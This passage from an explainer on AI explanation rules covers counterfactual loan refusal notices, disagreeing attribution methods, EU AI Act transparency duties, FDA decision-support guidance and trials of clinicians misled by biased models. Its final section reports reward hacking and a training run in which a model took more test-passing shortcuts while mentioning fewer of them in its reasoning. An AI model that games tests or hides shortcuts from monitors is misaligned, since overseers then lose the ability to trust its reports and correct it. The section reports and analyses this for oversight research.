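The method produces the advice to earn more when it uses the first group, and to have fewer enquiries when it uses the second. The applicant and the lender's rule are the same in both cases, so the advice changes only because the other customers differ. How much those customers' incomes vary has nothing to do with how hard it would be for this applicant to earn another 9,000.

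A change that secures a loan may be bad for the applicant in other ways. For example, a better-paid job may be far from a sick parent. The model may also change, so if the lender lowers its limit to two enquiries while the applicant is waiting, following the advice will have achieved nothing. Even if the model stays the same, an applicant who goes further than the advice recommends may be rejected, because some models approve a moderate value and reject a higher one. Loan terms can also vary, and an applicant who barely qualifies may get an expensive loan.

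Barocas and colleagues argue that repairing these faults creates new problems. To recommend changes that suit a person's life, the lender must learn more about that life and make judgments on the person's behalf, although the explanation was supposed to respect their autonomy. A lender free to choose among several true explanations can pick the one that serves its own interests. If it reveals enough to make the explanation reliable, it may give away the model it wanted to keep secret.

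Wachter and colleagues had already suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. The applicant to the points-based lender could then choose between earning more and making fewer enquiries. Several counterfactuals would not necessarily reveal the minimum income in our original example, because every one that leads to approval could leave the income at 34,000. The applicant also needs to know which changes would undo the approval. A legal standard could require notices to include both this information and several counterfactuals, though several counterfactuals alone are a reasonable minimum.

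### Different methods, different reasons

A lender with a complicated model often uses an attribution method to choose the principal reasons, but different methods can give different reasons for the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six popular methods on several kinds of data, including credit applications. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, on their order and on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their work and had no principled way to resolve them.

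The applicant with an income of 25,000 and five enquiries shows how this happens. Baseline Shapley, as described earlier, gives each factor a score of one half. A simpler method changes one factor at a time to the value of an approved applicant and records whether the decision changes. It gives both factors zero, because changing only one still leads to refusal. Both calculations are right, but they measure different things, and only the first produces anything a lender could put in a notice.

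The official US comments accept methods of picking factors that can give different results. For a lender that awards points, one method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants instead.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
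| Income | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Enquiries | 10 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 30 |

Income ranks first in one comparison and enquiries rank first in the other. The lender could list both if they were the only factors, but with twenty factors, the choice of method may determine which four the applicant is told about. The regulation does not require the lender to disclose which method it used, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully send the same person different reasons.

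This problem would remain even if lenders checked their approximations, as the bureau demands, because both shortfalls in the table are exact. Regulators could reduce it by specifying which question a reason must answer. A comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to applicants who want to succeed next time, because it shows what kept them from passing.

### Can applicants act on what they learn?

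In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), Harry Cheon, Anneke Wernerfelt and colleagues tested whether the usual reasons point to anything an applicant could change. For each feature, they calculate the chance that changing it alone, to a value the person could realistically reach, would lead to the desired result. Suppose our first applicant could reduce their five enquiries to any number from zero to four. Four of those five values lead to approval, so enquiries score 80%. Income scores zero because no change in income would help.

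For the applicant who fails both conditions, each factor scores zero because acting on only one would not change the decision. Both still belong on a US notice as reasons. In tests on lending data, the researchers found that common attribution methods often produced such "reasons without recourse". They calculated what people could achieve without asking anyone to read a notice, so their results show the most an applicant could gain from the reasons.

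In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Ronal Singh, Tim Miller and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary counterfactual explanations with ones that also recommended actions. In scenarios about credit scores and employee satisfaction, people generally preferred the explanations with recommendations, though this varied by person and situation. The study measured what people liked, and they may like advice that they could not carry out or that would not work.

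*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer, 2022) tested what people achieved with counterfactuals. Participants played a game in which they chose food for imaginary aliens and were then shown choices that would have worked better. They learned more from the counterfactuals closest to their own choices than from ones the researchers had adjusted to resemble realistic cases. This gives some support to looking for the small changes that would alter a decision. But players could try again within seconds, whereas a refused applicant may wait a year and get one more attempt.

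The experiment on interval counterfactuals described earlier suggests that notices might work better with ranges than with single values. For example, a notice could state that the lender accepts up to three enquiries and an income of 30,000 or more. Researchers could give this notice and the three above to different groups, one notice per group, and ask whether someone with one enquiry and an income of 28,000 would get the loan. Anyone who answers yes has misunderstood the rule, even if the notice was lawful.

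## What must those who use or inspect a system be told?

A refusal letter only has to explain one decision. The loan officers who use a model and the inspectors who check it may find a description of the system more useful than an explanation of any single output.

### What the AI Act requires of makers

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Among other things, the instructions cover:

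- the system's intended purpose;
- its accuracy, and how the maker measured it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate;
- any features that help to explain its output, where applicable;
- the arrangements for human oversight.

Article 14 requires the maker, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

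Suppose the lender bought its model from a software company. The company might state in its instructions that the model suits salaried applicants, that it predicts repayment correctly 80% of the time but less often for people new to borrowing, and that a refusal means the applicant failed at least one of two conditions. A loan officer who knows this can refer self-employed applicants and first-time borrowers to a colleague. The officer could not work out whom to refer from an explanation of one refusal, even a perfectly faithful one.

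A company whose system cannot explain its outputs could use the phrase "where applicable" to argue that it has no explanatory features to describe. It would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output, but Article 13 doesn't define how much transparency is enough for this.

Neither article applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement described in the previous section covers both, so the start date for credit models is 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish technical standards. Once these are official, the law will presume that a maker who follows them has met the corresponding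 duties, so the standards may settle in practice what Article 13 leaves open.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Francesco Sovrano, Giulia Vilone and Michael Lognoul score ten explanation methods by how well they suit the Act's different duties. They first translate the legal text into properties an explanation should have. Besides Articles 13 and 14, they consider Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, and Article 11, which requires technical documentation that authorities can use to check compliance.

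| Property of the explanation | Affected person (Art. 86) | Deployer (Arts. 13–14) | Inspector (Art. 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only features that influenced the output | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no feature that did | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Not required | Required to a reasonable degree | Required |
| Stays similar for similar cases (stability) | Required | Required | Required |
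| Is hard to manipulate | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Uses few features | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Gives fine detail | Not required | Not required | Required |

The first three properties make up faithfulness, the next two robustness, and the last two complexity. A method must also suit the situation in which it is used. For example, methods that only explain individual outputs can't be used for the technical documentation, which has to describe the whole system before anyone uses it.

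The researchers then rated each method from 1 to 5 on every property. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. The ratings are relative, so a 4 means only that a method is better than those rated 3 in this group.

Each category's score is the weighted average of its ratings, each divided by 5. A required property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores for the categories that the provision covers.

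SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods based on the same idea as the baseline Shapley method described earlier, is an example of how this works for Articles 13 and 14. It is rated 5, 5 and 3 on the three faithfulness properties, and 4 and 4 on robustness. The paper gives no weight for "reasonable" coverage, but its published result implies 0.75.

Faithfulness = (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) ÷ 2.5 = 0.88

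Robustness = (0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.80

Total = (0.88 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.84

The paper publishes the top three totals for each provision. The others in the table below follow from its ratings.

| Method | What it produces | Score for Arts. 13–14 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A score for each feature | 0.84 |
| RuleSHAP | If-then rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.70 |
| Partial dependence plots | Charts of the average output as one feature varies | 0.65 |
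| CEM | Features whose presence or absence is enough for the output | 0.64 |
| RuleFit | If-then rules taken from many decision trees | 0.63 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.61 |
| LIME | A simple imitation of the model near one case | 0.30 |

### How much depends on the raters

The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings stayed the same. This offers limited reassurance, because they did not vary the ratings, which are more subjective than the weights.

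For Articles 13 and 14, one extra point for stability adds 0.05 to a method's total. CEM got the lowest possible rating, 1, because its results can change from one run to the next. A rating of 2 would raise its score to 0.69 and move it from fourth place to third. The same extra point would also put RuleFit, DiCE or ICE third. ICE is a variant of the partial dependence plot that draws a separate curve for every case instead of one average curve.

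SHAP's lead for deployers is more secure, but the paper bases SHAP's top marks on exact calculations and notes that approximations, which large models often need, can be less faithful. Suppose a rater took one point off each of SHAP's two perfect marks for this reason, and two points off stability because random sampling makes the results vary. SHAP's total would fall to 0.67, behind RuleSHAP.

For the inspector's documentation, changing one rating by a single point could change which method ranks first. SHAP scores 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73 and partial dependence plots 0.70. Lowering SHAP's rating for fine detail from 3 to 2 would reduce its total to 0.69, below both others. Sovrano, a member of the team that gave the ratings, also developed RuleSHAP. The ratings may still be right, but this is a good reason to have independent experts repeat them.

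Interpreting the law also involves judgment. The researchers do not count brevity when they rate methods for deployers, although Article 13 asks for concise instructions. They could reply that they are rating methods for extracting information, which somebody else can shorten before a deployer reads it. If they had required few features for deployers, as they do for Article 86, SHAP would still come first with a score of 0.76, but partial dependence plots would drop from third to sixth.

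No deployer took part, which is a more basic limitation. The earlier Shapley scores of one half each for income and enquiries are correct and come from the highest-scoring type of method, but a loan officer who reads them still cannot tell the applicant what the limits are. The researchers warn that the scores they give to methods are not proof of compliance, and they propose case studies with real systems. For now, those scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist of methods to test on deployers.

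### Can a clinician check the recommendation?

US medical rules put a more practical question, which is whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The answer helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued in final form on 29 January 2026, software for clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions:

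- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces;
- it works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines;
- it supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment;
- it enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their own patients. The output should also flag relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

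Much of this information describes the product rather than explaining a single output, a distinction made in the first section. But the guidance adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as how it matched the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea of a verifiable explanation, because clinicians can look up the guideline and check the match.

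The FDA considers software for critical, urgent decisions unable to meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the information. An explanation that is adequate in a clinic can therefore be inadequate in an emergency room. The FDA's guidance also advises developers to put the most important information first to avoid overload, and says that some may need to test whether clinicians can use the information. It sets no pass mark for these tests, and its recommendations are not binding.

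Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device however well its results are explained. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, published jointly by the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024, recommends telling users about a device's purpose, performance, training data, known biases and gaps, such as groups of patients poorly represented in the data. It recommends sharing the device's logic, meaning how it reached a result, only when that information is available and easy to understand.

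The regulated product may therefore come with less explanation than the unregulated one. This makes some sense, because the regulator often examines evidence about a device before doctors use it, while the clinician may be the only one who checks software that falls outside the rules. But doctors who use imaging systems then depend heavily on that evidence covering patients like theirs.

### When the model is biased

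In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty system. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a likely cause.

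Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that always predicted that pneumonia was likely in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, which showed the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased models' heatmaps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which an attentive clinician might have taken as a warning.

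| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a useful partial benefit, but the heatmaps did not come close to undoing the harm. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this systematic way, so many may not have known what to look for.

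Newer trials fit this pattern. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. One kind of explanation marked the relevant area of the image, and the other compared the image with examples from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with comparisons. When the advice was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with marked areas and 26.1% with comparisons. Marked areas also led physicians to accept the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

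Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave dermatologists explanations in their own terms, such as irregular pigment in a certain part of a mole. The explanations raised the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system but did not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate than AI advice alone did.

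All three experiments used prepared cases, and doctors may take more care with real patients. Still, the results cast doubt on heatmaps as a way to satisfy Article 14, which aims to help people notice malfunctions and resist automation bias. The heatmaps did little for either. Telling doctors that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 might help more, because they would know which cases to distrust. The warning about unusual apartments had this kind of effect in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, but a trial would be needed before assuming the same for hospitals.

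### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers of general-purpose language models can also use the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A person or a second program can read this text for signs that the model is doing something its developers do not want. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) made monitoring this reasoning a subject of joint research with the UK's AI Security Institute.

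Developers look in particular for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might produce one that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the shortcut appears in the model's reasoning, an overseer can find it easily.

In October 2026, Google published evidence that training can make this source less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts fell on the model's written reasoning by accident. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

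- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had probably grown.

A penalty of this kind can make the model take fewer shortcuts or just mention them less, since either change avoids the penalty. Similarly, a lender that disciplined staff for giving embarrassing reasons in refusal letters might get better decisions, or only letters that left those reasons out.

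To see what the change means for an overseer, suppose the model takes a shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 answers at first and in 126 by the end, and never mentions a shortcut it did not take. These rates are invented, but the shares of shortcuts that go unmentioned come from Google.

| Per 1,000 answers | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
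| Answers whose reasoning looks clean | 911 | 920 |
| Chance that a clean-looking answer hides a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

At the end of training, more of the reasoning mentions no shortcut, but when it mentions none, the model is four times as likely to have taken one as it was at the start. At the start, knowing whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut removes 81% of the overseer's uncertainty (measured in bits, as in the earlier section) about whether the model took one, but by the end it removes only 52%.

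The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

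Overseers therefore need to know how a developer trained the model's reasoning, as well as what the reasoning contains. They also need other evidence, such as the finished program or a log of the model's actions. Without such evidence, nobody could have counted the shortcuts that the model did not mention.
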